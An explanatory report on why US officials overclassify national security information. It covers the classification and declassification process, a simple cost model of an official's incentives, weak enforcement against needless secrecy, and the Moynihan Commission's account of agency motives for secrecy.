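# Why US officials overclassify information, why the habit has lasted, and what it means for secret government work on frontier AI

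## How the US classification system works and what counts as overclassification

Classification is how the US government restricts access to information whose disclosure could harm the country's defense or foreign relations. An official decides that the information needs protection and marks it with one of three levels of secrecy. People may then read it only if they have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for official work. Overclassification means classifying information when the rules do not justify it, at too high a level, or for too long.

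Presidents, rather than Congress, have written nearly all the classification rules, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The current rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and follows separate rules.

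The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, issues the directives that put the order into practice, inspects agencies and reports to the president every year. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), made up of senior officials from the main national security departments and the National Archives, rules on appeals against agencies' classification decisions. The president and congressional leaders appoint the nine members of the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which advises on what the government should release but cannot release anything itself. Complaints about excess secrecy come from within the government as well as from outside critics. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the office's director listed overclassification among the system's longstanding problems.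 The Moynihan Commission, which Congress created, reached much the same view in 1997.

### The decision to classify

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information must be secret. The president, the vice president, agency heads and a few other officials whom the president designates can make this decision, as can subordinates who have been delegated the authority in writing. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 such delegations to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) for fiscal 2024.

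An official can classify information only under four conditions. The official must have classification authority. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. The official must also conclude that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and be able to identify or describe that damage. The more damage the official expects, the higher the classification level.

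| Level | Damage expected from unauthorized disclosure | Delegations of authority at this level, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage | 4 |
| Secret | Serious damage | 963 |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | 694 |

The order defines damage to national security as harm to the national defense or foreign relations, but it does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave". The official does not have to describe the expected damage on the document. The marking must give a reason for classification, but citing the category is enough.

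Under the Obama administration's order, if there is "significant doubt about the need to classify information ..." If the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one. But the order gives outsiders no right to enforce the doubt rule in court. It also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection.

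In an invented example, a Navy engineer writes a six-page report in March 2012 on a new harbor radar, noting that it loses small wooden boats beyond two miles. The head of the engineer's division, who has the authority to classify information up to Secret, reasons that an adversary who knew the range could bring a boat into a naval port unseen. She judges that this would be serious damage and classifies the finding as Secret. The report now carries markings that give the classification level, her name or an identifier, her office, the reason for classification and a declassification date. The markings also show which portions are secret, so the pages on the radar's price and maintenance schedule stay unclassified inside a document marked Secret.

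She has some freedom over the date. The order requires her to look first for a specific date or event after which the information will no longer be sensitive, such as the radar's retirement. If she cannot name one, the default is ten years. She may set a longer period, up to 25 years, if she decides that the sensitivity requires it, and she chooses the full 25.

### Copying the decision into new documents

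Derivative classification means marking a new document as classified because it repeats or draws on information that is already classified. It requires no original classification authority, and ISOO explains that most people with a security clearance can do it. These people vastly outnumber the officials who can classify originally. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones in fiscal 2017, the last year with a government-wide count.

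Derivative classifiers often work from a classification guide, an agency's written list of which facts are secret, at what level and for how long. An official with original authority must personally approve each guide. In the invented case, the division head's decision becomes a line in a Navy guide that classifies detection range against small craft as Secret for 25 years. Two years later, an analyst drafting a budget memo mentions the range in one sentence, finds the line in the guide and marks the sentence Secret. He must identify himself on the memo and record where the classification came from. If he draws on several sources with different declassification dates, he must use the latest date. He does not have to ask whether disclosure would still do harm, because the order requires him to respect the division head's 2012 decision.

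### The routes to release

Declassification is the official decision that information no longer needs to be secret. The order requires it as soon as information stops meeting the standards for classification, and the decision belongs mainly to the agency that classified the information. Agencies must review their guides periodically, but an individual document usually comes up for declassification when someone requests it or a set date arrives.

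Suppose a historian learns of the radar report in 2024. The historian can request it through mandatory declassification review, which is open to any US citizen, permanent resident or US organization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). If the request describes the report well enough for the Navy to find it with reasonable effort, the Navy must review it unless it has done so in the past two years. If the Navy refuses to release the report, the historian can appeal within the Navy and then to ISCAP. The panel's rulings bind every agency, and only the president can overturn them. Rulings can be slow, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) put the backlog at over 1,200 appeals.

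The other way is a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for federal records. The Congressional Research Service considers the act of limited use for declassification because it exempts properly classified information. It suits records that no longer meet the standards for secrecy, such as old papers of mostly historical value. Its advantage is that a requester can sue if the agency refuses. But while the historian's case is before a federal court, ISCAP will not hear an appeal on the same issue.

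Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on December 31 of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has requested declassification or reviewed them. For the radar report, that date is December 31, 2037, though several rules can change it.

- **File blocks.** An agency may keep related records together as a block, and the 25 years then run from the newest record in it. If the report sits in a file that continues to 2021, it stays secret until the end of 2046.
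- **Exemptions.** The Navy can ask to withhold specific information on one of nine grounds, for example that release would reveal current vulnerabilities of a system. It must give notice at least a year ahead, and ISCAP can refuse. A successful exemption lasts at most until the report is 50 years old, in 2062. Beyond that the order protects mainly the identities of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction, although agencies can propose further exemptions in extraordinary cases. At 75 years any extension needs ISCAP's formal approval.
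- **Referral.** A record that contains several agencies' information goes to each of them, so that each can decide on its own part. The order allows an agency a year to answer a referral from the National Declassification Center, the office at the National Archives that coordinates this work. An agency that misses the deadline loses its claim to keep its part secret.

ISOO keeps adjusting the details of declassification. In July 2026, its *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) announced guidance on which historical information reviewers should and should not send to the State Department. In August, ISOO (2026) published a new list of the exemptions that ISCAP has approved and of the agencies that may receive referrals.

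Say the Navy has retired the radar by 2037 and claims no exemption. But one paragraph of the report repeats a CIA assessment of a foreign navy's boats, so that page goes to the CIA, which clears it in the autumn of 2038. Staff mark the report as declassified, and a reader can open it 26 years after the engineer wrote it.

Documents can stay classified for much longer than 25 years. Clark (2026), writing on ISOO's blog, described five Navy situation reports from Operation Urgent Fury, the 1983 invasion of Grenada. ISCAP released them in March 2026 and declassified four of them, all originally Secret, in full. In August 2026 the panel released 38 documents from the files of Louis B. Nichols, an assistant director of the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover. The newest dated from 1975. These papers reached the panel because someone pressed for their release, so they are a poor guide to the average wait.

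The House and Senate intelligence committees also have procedures for disclosing classified information, and Congress can order a declassification review by statute. The president can declassify any executive branch document, as President Biden's 2021 order on the September 11 records illustrates.

### What counts as overclassification

When Congress told inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal agencies, to study overclassification, there was no generally accepted definition of it. ISOO supplied a working one, which the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2013. Information is overclassified if it fails one or more of the standards in section 1.1 of the order, which sets the four conditions for classifying information. The rules on level and duration are elsewhere in the order, so a literal reading of ISOO's definition covers documents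 that should never have been classified, but not those classified at the wrong level or for too long.

The broader usage also covers those cases, which the radar report can illustrate. If the division head had marked the maintenance schedule Secret, that would be needless classification, since nobody could describe the damage from its release. If she had marked the detection range Top Secret while expecting only serious damage, the level would be too high, and a port commander cleared only for Secret could not read about the gap in his own defenses. If the Navy scrapped the radar in 2020 but the finding stayed Secret until 2037, the marking would have been right in 2012 and become overclassification later because nobody reviewed it.

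Information can also be marked correctly and still reach too few people. The Navy might limit the report to a short list of names, or place it in a special access program, which adds restrictions beyond those normal for its level. A Coast Guard officer who patrols the same harbor and has the right clearance would never hear of the two-mile limit. Strictly, this is an error about access, since the level and date are right, but it belongs with the others because it also withholds information from people who could use it, with no gain in security.

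A reviewer can quickly check whether a memo carries the right markings. It is harder to judge whether the information deserved protection, and an audit can easily skip that question. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticized the Defense Department's inspector general for examining mainly how officials classify information and giving little attention to what they classify.

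Excess secrecy can keep information from officials as well as from historians and voters. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that the National Security Agency had held information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, in January 2000. The agency had not distributed the information, and no other agency asked for it, though asking would have been enough to get it. The Commission blamed a system in which people must show a "need to know" before they see anything, because such a system works only if someone can tell in advance who will need what. The case is evidence that information was shared too narrowly, but it does not show that the information was wrongly classified. The Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* highlights the Commission's belief that public opinion, and with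 it the president's options, might have been different if Americans had known more about the danger from al Qaeda, but nobody can test that belief. The Commission had better support for its explanation that officials shared too little because they risked criminal, civil and administrative penalties for sharing information, could expect few rewards for it, and faced no punishment for withholding it.

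## Why an official in doubt chooses to classify

An official deciding whether to classify information can make two mistakes. She can fail to classify information whose release does harm, or she can classify information that is harmless. If the first mistake comes to light, investigators may trace it to her. The second does a little harm to many people, such as an analyst who never sees a useful report or a historian who waits decades for a file, and they seldom know whom to blame. An official who thinks about her own career will therefore lean toward secrecy, even if she is honest and wants to follow the rules.

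A simple model shows how strongly an official in doubt might favor classifying. It best fits officials with original classification authority, because derivative classifiers mostly copy someone else's decisions. But some derivative classifiers also have to use their judgment. Of the nine classification guides that ISOO examined in fiscal 2024, three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user.

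### The official's costs and the public's costs

Let q be the chance that releasing the information does harm. If it does, the official faces blame B. If she classifies something harmless, she bears a personal cost k. The model treats leaving information unclassified as releasing it, although many unclassified documents never leave the government. On average, leaving the information unclassified costs her q × B, and classifying it costs her (1 − q) × k. She is better off classifying when the first figure is larger, which is when

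q > k / (k + B).

The public's threshold has the same form, with the damage from a harmful release in place of B and the harm from needless secrecy in place of k. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Whose costs | Cost of a harmful release | Cost of needless secrecy | Classify if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official | 100 | 1 | about 1% |
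| The official, if needless secrecy costs her nothing | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| The public | 20 | 10 | about 33% |

With these figures, the official overclassifies everything whose release has a 1% to 33% chance of causing harm. Suppose the radar report from the earlier example also gives the number of operators on the night watch, and the division head sees a 10% chance that this would help an attacker. Her expected loss is 10 if she leaves it unclassified and 0.9 if she classifies it, so she classifies it. The public's expected loss is 2 from release and 9 from secrecy, so release would be better for the public.

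Harm to the official is damage to her career and harm to the public is damage to the country, so only the ratio within each row matters. For the official, a harmful release is 100 times as bad as needless secrecy, and for the public it is twice as bad. Her threshold would match the public's if k rose to 50 or B fell to 2. Small changes to either would close little of the gap.

If k is zero, she classifies whenever she can imagine any harm at all. Lin (2014), in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, argues that this is close to the normal case. Classifiers and their agencies pay nothing each time they classify something, and people overuse what is free to them unless something else restrains them. Secrecy does cost money, for guards, safes, clearances and separate computer networks, but the person who chooses the marking doesn't pay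 for these.

### Penalties on paper and penalties imposed

The executive order treats the two mistakes much more evenly than the model does. The order, published on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, allows sanctions against anyone who "knowingly, willfully, or negligently" discloses properly classified information to unauthorized people. The same sanctions apply to anyone who classifies information in violation of the order. They include a reprimand, suspension without pay, removal from the job and loss of access to classified information. An agency must promptly remove the classification authority of anyone who shows reckless disregard or a pattern of error in applying the classification standards.

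*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), by Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, traces how these provisions have grown stricter over time. President Nixon's order provided only for a reprimand, and only for repeated abuse. President Carter's order added suspension and removal for officials who knowingly and willfully broke the rules, and the current order also covers negligence.

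Criminal law punishes disclosure but has no matching offense for needless classification. According to the Brennan Center's *Overclassification and National Security Whistleblowing*, an employee who gives classified evidence of misconduct to the media faces prosecution under the Espionage Act even if officials classified it to hide the misconduct. This does not bear directly on the choice to classify, however, because an official with classification authority who decides in good faith that a fact needs no protection has not leaked a secret. She mostly risks criticism, a stalled career or the loss of her clearance. The threat of prison applies to people who disclose information that is already classified, though it may also make officials more cautious in general.

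In practice, the penalties for overclassification have gone unused. Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any classifier had ever lost classification authority or a job for overclassifying. Three years later Aftergood (2014), in *Overclassification*, knew of no finding that a classifier had willfully or culpably broken the order's rules. A Marine Corps officer had recently tested those rules by complaining to ISOO about the classification of "trophy images", including one of Marines urinating on human remains in Afghanistan.

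J. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, made an earlier complaint. In 2010 the government had indicted Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, under the Espionage Act, partly for keeping an email that the agency had classified as Secret. Leonard read the email and concluded that nothing in it met the standards for classification. In July 2011 he asked ISOO to seek sanctions against the officials responsible, and wrote that he had never seen a more willful example of improper classification.

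John Fitzpatrick, then ISOO's director, rejected the complaint in December 2012. *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) reports that he found no violation in classifying the email or keeping it classified, and noted that the agency had declassified it during the case. Leonard replied that the original marking had been "reflexive" and that his main objection was to the senior officials who later relied on it to prosecute someone. Fitzpatrick answered that ISOO had no authority over decisions to investigate or prosecute.

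The case is weak evidence of how the government would treat a clear violation, because the two men disagreed about whether a violation had occurred. But it shows that the sanctions are hard to use. The standard for classification is a judgment about possible damage, so an official can nearly always give a reason for a marking. Fitzpatrick told FAS that the system prioritizes preventing disclosure and that overclassification is "less generally policed against".

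### The chance that anyone notices

A penalty affects behavior only if people expect someone to catch them. The model's k is therefore the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. ISOO's inspections give a rough idea of that chance. It reviewed 161 classified documents in fiscal 2024. If agencies still make about 49 million derivative decisions a year, as they did in fiscal 2017, ISOO inspects roughly one in 304,000.

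This estimate is crude. Its figures are seven years apart, and the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that ISOO stopped publishing the count because the agencies' data were poor. A decision is also not always a separate document. One agency that reported creating hundreds of classified documents had mostly counted email replies and forwards. A better comparison uses figures from around 2010, when ISOO was examining about 2,000 documents a year and agencies reported nearly 77 million decisions, or about one inspection for every 38,500 decisions. Both estimates put the share inspected far below 1%.

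Even if the penalty for needless classification were 100, the same as the blame for a harmful release, one chance in 304,000 of an inspection would make k about 0.0003. The official would still classify almost anything that carried a risk, because needless classification is so much less likely to be detected than a harmful release.

Agencies also inspect themselves, and they told ISOO that this work took the equivalent of 649 full-time employees in fiscal 2024. If each employee reviewed 1,000 documents a year, which is a guess, they would cover about 1.3% of 49 million decisions. The official's threshold would then be about 1.3%, but only if the reviewers caught every needless marking and punished it as severely as a harmful release. Actual enforcement is much weaker. In fiscal 2005, ISOO visited 18 agencies and found that seven had no self-inspection program and seven more had programs that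 did not look at classified documents. When ISOO finds a violation, it can require the agency to declassify the information, but it cannot punish the classifier and instead reports the violation to the agency, which decides whether to impose a sanction.

A harmful release can go unnoticed too. A foreign intelligence service that learns something from an unclassified memo will not announce it, so the official's B should also be reduced. The reduction is smaller for information that already carries a marking, because a security officer who finds it on an unclassified computer does not need to show that it did any harm. The Defense Department agency that checks contractors carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and recorded 815 violations, nearly 60% of them "data spills", according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*.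 By comparison, ISOO made five inspections in fiscal 2024. Even the contractor checks cover less than 40% of the inspections required, according to HSToday's *GAO: Improved Risk Management and Stakeholder Engagement Needed*.

### Why insiders rarely object

People who work with a document are best placed to notice a needless marking. The order says that authorized holders of classified information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge markings they believe are wrong, and it forbids retribution for doing so. If their agency rejects the challenge, they can appeal to ISCAP.

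Few holders of classified information use their right to challenge its classification. In fiscal 2010, they brought 722 formal challenges, more than twice as many as the year before, while officials made nearly 77 million classification decisions. Goitein and Shapiro calculated that if only 10% of those decisions were wrong, insiders had challenged about one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. The true share may be even lower, because some challengers argue that unclassified information should be classified. About 16% of the challenges succeeded at least in part.

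The Brennan Center report gives several reasons why challenges are rare. Many employees did not know they could bring one, and some agencies had no procedure for it. A challenge goes to an official with original classification authority over the information, who may have made the decision being challenged. The challenger has to spend time on the case and may annoy colleagues, and the order offers no reward for winning. In the terms of the model, the employee bears the burden of a challenge that almost entirely benefits other people.

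In fiscal 2024, only one insider's challenge reached ISCAP. An employee or other authorized holder at the National Security Agency had contested a marking, and the panel upheld the agency's decision but told it to mark more precisely which portions were secret. The single appeal suggests that a classifier has little reason to fear a ruling from the panel. It does not show how often insiders object, because they may have settled other disputes inside their agencies that year.

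### What raises the blame for a release

Official inquiries have described the fear of blame since the 1950s. The Coolidge Committee, which studied secrecy at the Defense Department, found that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for letting sensitive information out but rarely for overprotecting it. A House subcommittee under John Moss and the 9/11 Commission both described a similar imbalance. These are general judgments, not counts of officials punished for an honest decision not to classify. Such a count would be the best evidence of how large B is.

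Political scientists call this behavior blame avoidance. People in public office often work harder to avoid blame for a visible failure than to win credit for an equal success. The idea supports the model but also limits it, because an official who fears blame can spread it instead of classifying. She can ask a superior to approve the release or point to a guide that allows it. Where that is easy, her B may be much lower than 100.

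Large leaks probably raise B. In 2010, WikiLeaks published a vast collection of military reports and diplomatic cables that an Army intelligence analyst had copied from a classified network. In October 2011, President Obama ordered changes to the security of such networks and set up an Insider Threat Task Force, on which ISOO serves. Insider threat programs look for employees who might steal or expose secrets. By contrast, the executive order on classification requires agencies to have a secure channel for complaints about overclassification, which depends on someone reporting the problem.

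Training may strengthen the same impression. The yearly refresher courses at the agencies ISOO inspected in fiscal 2024 met the requirements, which include teaching staff about the penalties for espionage. But four of the agencies could not prove that all their original classifiers had received their annual training, which must cover how to avoid overclassification. One agency's course for derivative classifiers also left out some of the required material on what the order forbids people to classify.

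But in the model, more fear only slightly increases how much an official classifies. If a large leak doubles B from 100 to 200, her threshold falls only from about 1% to 0.5%. She was already classifying nearly everything that carried a risk, so she has few documents left to add. By this reasoning, leaks and insider-threat programs may affect how freely officials share secrets more than how much new information they classify.

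Blame may also vary with rank. In December 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put nonpublic information at risk by sending it from a personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The report's only recommendation was that Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, review its procedures for marking classified information. A companion report recommended better training for senior officials. An inspector general recommends changes and does not impose punishments, so this is only a hint that a cabinet member faces milder consequences for exposing information than an analyst would.

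The imbalance can reverse. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who feared that Bill Pulte, a political appointee, could declassify a great deal if he did not care about the damage. An appointee with the president's support may expect little blame for a harmful release. If B fell to 1 while k stayed at 1, his threshold would be 50%, above the public's 33%, and he would release some information that the public would want him to protect.

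### Haste, convenience and confusion

Goitein and Shapiro list fear of blame as one of five pressures toward secrecy. The others are a culture of secrecy in agencies, the wish to hide misconduct or incompetence, the wish to carry out policy without interference, and lack of time. They add that little counters these pressures, because classifying is easy, nobody holds classifiers accountable for excess, training on the limits of their authority is poor, and those who challenge bad decisions get no reward.

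Even officials who have no fear can overclassify because they lack time. Before leaving a document unclassified, an official must check that it contains nothing sensitive, but an official who classifies it can often skip that check. The Project on National Security Reform, an independent group that studied the system for the Defense Department, heard from former officials in the defense secretary's office who had worked under intense time pressure. They admitted to classifying virtually all their papers on pending decisions.

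If the official also gains s by classifying, for example by saving time, the threshold in the model becomes (k − s) / (k + B). When k is 1, a time saving worth 1 lowers the threshold to zero, so a busy official classifies even documents that she believes are harmless. The gain s can also include avoiding embarrassment, postponing an argument with Congress, or getting superiors' attention. The Brennan Center report cites a general who told a secrecy expert that he read only papers marked Top Secret.

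The procedures do little to slow the official down. She does not have to write down the damage she expects from disclosure, and on many classified computer systems she can choose a marking from a menu with default settings. In one extreme case, someone stamped "Top Secret" on the Justice Department's first memo authorizing waterboarding and followed none of the other steps required to classify it. The stamp still kept the details of the interrogation program from the public for years.

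The American Interest's *Too Many Secrets* (2012) disputes the view that officials deliberately classify too much, and attributes the problem mainly to confusion. Most people who submit their writing for review honestly believe it is unclassified, but reviewers disagree because the rules are so unclear. The article also warns that more watchdogs would be costly and would alienate the policymakers who depend on secrecy.

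Confusion and self-protection can work together, since an official who does not understand the rules is more likely to be in doubt, and the penalties then give her a reason to classify. If confusion were the whole problem, officials would fail to protect real secrets about as often as they classified harmless facts. If the penalties matter, most mistakes should be overclassification. ISOO's inspectors look for both kinds of error, but the office's report for fiscal 2024 gives no separate count of each.

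The difference matters for reform because a threat of punishment may not change what officials do if they sincerely believe that their markings are right. Lin writes that national security staff commonly accept that overclassification is widespread but think it happens mainly in other offices. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, Goitein and Shapiro wanted classifiers to explain each decision in writing. FAS welcomed their idea of a trial in a 2011 commentary of the same title, but doubted that written explanations would necessarily lead people to classify less.

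### When caution is right

The gap between the official's threshold and the public's depends on the assumption that a harmful release is only twice as bad for the public as needless secrecy, which is plainly wrong for some information. If a harmful release of a foreign agent's name would do 5,000 units of damage and needless secrecy would do 10, the public would want the name released only when the risk of harm was below about 0.2%. An official who released names whenever the risk was below 1% would be too careless. Her 1% threshold is right for the public when a harmful release is 100 times as bad as needless secrecy. An agency can also release withheld information later, but a release is hard to undo.

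These are good reasons for caution about sources, codes and weapons designs. They are weaker for the night-watch roster, and classifying everything that carries a 1% risk is hard to reconcile with the order's rule against classifying in cases of significant doubt. The skewed penalties cause more overclassification when more documents fall between the two thresholds. They change many decisions if a large share of information carries a small risk, but few if most of it is obviously dangerous or obviously harmless. Nobody knows how the risks are distributed, so the model cannot show how large the effect is.

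Another argument for caution is that harmless facts can become harmful when combined. Suppose the maintenance schedule shows that the radar is off on the first Tuesday of each month, and a staff newsletter mentions that the harbor's only patrol boat is inspected the same day. Neither fact would help an attacker much, but together they reveal a night when nobody is watching the harbor. An official who looks at the schedule alone will underestimate q.

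Under the order, officials can use this argument to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the items together reveal something new that meets the usual standards for classification. In the example, a document that put the two dates side by side could be classified Secret, while the schedule and the newsletter stayed unclassified. The official would have to identify the connection between the dates and the damage that revealing it could do.

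Officials can also use the argument more loosely, to justify classifying almost anything. A set of 100 facts contains 4,950 pairs, and no reviewer can check them all or know what an adversary has already collected. Almost any fact might be the one the adversary is missing, so q is never quite zero. An official who loses almost nothing personally by classifying a fact therefore has enough reason to do it.

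## Why agencies value secrecy: the Moynihan Commission's account

The Moynihan Commission looked to what agencies gain from secrecy to explain why they hold on to papers whose authors retired decades ago, and why they keep secrets from one another. Fear of blame can explain why an official classifies a new document, but it explains these habits less well.

Congress created the commission in the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal 1994 and 1995 and asked it both to protect secrets better and to reduce secrecy. The only earlier inquiry into secrecy established by statute was the Wright Commission, which reported in 1957 and gave much of its attention to the loyalty of government employees.

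The Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) concluded that the government classified too much. All twelve members agreed, including two who had run some of the most secretive agencies. John Deutch had led the CIA until late 1996, and Martin Faga had run the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites. The commission was also bipartisan. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, was the chairman, and Representative Larry Combest, a Texas Republican, was the vice chairman. Senator Jesse Helms and Representative Lee Hamilton were members too.

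The commission's staff interviewed officials, sent agencies questionnaires and read classified documents on site, including about 100 at the National Security Agency. The commission also heard from journalists and scientists who had tried to obtain records. It did not sample documents at random, so its cases can show that a motive exists but not how common it is.

### Secrecy as a form of regulation

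The commission's central claim, in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, is that secrecy is a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. Unlike most regulations, which limit what people may do, classification limits what they may know. A factory owner can read a new pollution limit, object to it and challenge it in court, but a historian often cannot tell that a classified file exists.

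Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* describes how Congress gradually opened up ordinary regulation. The Federal Register began publishing new rules in the 1930s. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave citizens ways to question rules and challenge them in court, and the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave them access to government files. But *A Culture of Secrecy*, the commission's historical appendix, notes that the 1946 act exempted military and foreign affairs functions from its procedures. Classification therefore developed outside the system that restrained other rules.

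Classification lacked three checks in particular.

- **Notice.** Presidents publish their orders on classification, but agency representatives largely drafted them behind closed doors. The public had some chance to comment on the 1978 and 1995 orders. Nobody announces the millions of individual decisions made under them.
- **A cost test.** Officials had to consider only whether disclosure would damage national security. They did not have to weigh that damage against the cost of keeping the secret. Of six orders that the commission compared, only President Carter's, in 1978, told officials to balance secrecy against the public's right to know.
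- **Outside review.** A court could examine a classification decision in a Freedom of Information Act case, but someone first had to know enough to request the record. The commission's chapter *Rethinking Classification* called congressional oversight of agencies' practices "virtually nonexistent". Within the executive branch, an interagency board set security policy by consensus, so its rules often went no further than the least willing agency would accept. Some agencies exempted themselves from parts of a draft directive on protecting classified information, over ISOO's objections.

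The comparison with regulation is limited because people must know about a pollution rule to obey it, while a detailed public notice of a secret could give the secret away. Some of the invisibility is unavoidable. The commission accepted this and asked for public principles and procedures, along with annual reports to Congress, instead of notice of each decision. Combest, in *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, agreed that secrecy was a form of regulation but wanted a clear distinction between necessary and unnecessary regulation. He wrote that if the system had to lean one way, it should lean toward secrecy.

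### Weber's official secret and the trade in secrets

The commission opened its hearings with the work of the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* was published in 1922, after his death. Weber argued that bureaucracies keep their knowledge and intentions secret to strengthen their position and avoid criticism (translated in Harper's *Weber*, 2009). He called the official secret their "specific invention" and thought they defended it far beyond what their work required. He also argued that a bureaucracy would resist a parliament's efforts to gather its own information, since a badly informed parliament has little power over it. If Weber was right, we would expect agencies to hide information from their overseers and rivals as well as from foreign enemies.

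Moynihan also drew on economics. An agency holds on to a secret until it can trade it for something, such as another agency's secret or access to a meeting. This makes the government a slow and inefficient market, because nobody knows what a secret is worth until they have seen it.

Moynihan's main example was VENONA, an Army project that began decoding Soviet intelligence messages in 1946 and identified spies inside the US government. From 1948 the Army passed the results to the FBI, which kept most of them in its director's vault. The CIA did not learn of the project until 1952, four years after an American cipher clerk had told the Soviet Union about it.

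The VENONA case supports Moynihan's theory less clearly than it first appears to. The messages showed that Soviet agents had infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor, which gave the Army and the FBI a good reason not to trust the new agency. Moynihan's foreword treats the episode as an example of power gained by withholding secrets, but the commission's historical appendix calls the two organizations "appropriately cautious". Moynihan also believed that President Truman had probably never been told about the messages. Aftergood (1999) corrected this in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, noting that some VENONA information did reach Truman.

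Operation SOLO is another example. In the early 1950s the FBI recruited Morris Childs, a leading American Communist who later traveled regularly to Moscow and Peking. Agencies normally protect an agent's identity, but according to the commission, the FBI kept Childs's role to itself for about two decades, through several presidencies, until it told President Ford in 1974.

Agencies also had little to gain from releasing old secrets. In *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, the commission cited an employee who explained that some officials regarded people who requested records as "the enemy" and felt that helping them "is not what we get paid for". When officials responsible for carrying out President Clinton's 1995 order met to discuss it, they spent much of the time on ways to avoid its requirements. Agencies had recently made some large releases, including over three million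 pages related to the Kennedy assassination, but the commission found that pressure from the public, the media or Congress had prompted every such project it described.

Moynihan developed these ideas in his book *Secrecy* (1998), which grew out of the historical appendix, according to The National Interest's *The Cult of Secrecy*. He traced the secrecy system to the Espionage Act of 1917 and argued that it had outlasted the conditions that produced it. The review *D.C. Confidential* (2016) summarizes his view that keeping information from enemies had become less important than ritual and separating insiders from outsiders.

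Aftergood thought that the book overlooked recent progress. Moynihan wrote that the system showed no sign of receding, but agencies had declassified about 400 million pages in the previous two years. The executive branch had started most of this work, with some pressure from advocacy groups, and Congress had opposed much of it. In 1997 majorities in both houses voted against revealing the total intelligence budget. Congress was helping to keep secrets, which fits poorly with Weber's picture of a bureaucracy withholding them from a parliament that wants the information.

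### The evidence for each motive

The commission and later writers name several reasons why agencies keep needless secrets, and some have much better evidence than others.

**Avoiding embarrassment.** Senator John Kerry, who had worked on a Senate inquiry into missing and captured American soldiers, estimated that at most a couple of hundred pages from the thousands of documents the committee examined still deserved classification. He said the purpose was more often than not to hide "negative political information". As solicitor general in 1971, Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that classifiers in general worried mainly about embarrassment. His opinion carries weight because he had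 argued the opposite side. But both men inferred the motive from what the documents contained, and neither cited a classifier who admitted it.

**Protecting turf and budgets.** VENONA and SOLO are the main evidence that agencies guard secrets from rivals, but both also have an innocent explanation. The commission suggested that agencies had blocked the Wright Commission's plan for a central security office because they did not want outsiders interfering with their secrets, but it called this conjecture. The evidence that agencies use secrecy to protect their budgets is even weaker. In October 1996 the *Washington Times* published details of a Top Secret CIA report on Russia's control of its nuclear weapons, which helped advocates of an expensive missile defense system. The episode suggests that officials may release secrets selectively to win arguments about spending, but it is not evidence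 that an agency classified the report to protect its own funds.

**Prestige.** In the early 1970s, almost 60,000 people had the authority to classify information originally. Studies found that many held it simply as a mark of status, and by 1995 agencies had cut the number to fewer than 5,400. The cut suggests that most of the 60,000 had not needed the authority, but it shows little about how much secrecy prestige creates, because original classifiers made only about 6% of classification decisions.

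Moynihan also thought that officials valued information more if it was secret. In 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. US agencies received the results, but the government still went ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, hoping to start a popular revolt. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified, which is plausible but impossible to test.

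The commission had its best evidence for habit as a reason for secrecy, because it could check the documents and ask the people who had marked them. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives as Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. Without the name, the memo would have been unclassified. Another agency classified the agenda for a meeting with the commission because of a single word. When the commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was, "This is just the way we prepare our materials." Terry Anderson, a journalist held hostage in Lebanon for seven years, requested government records about his captivity and received papers that included foreign newspaper clippings, which agencies had classified after filing them.

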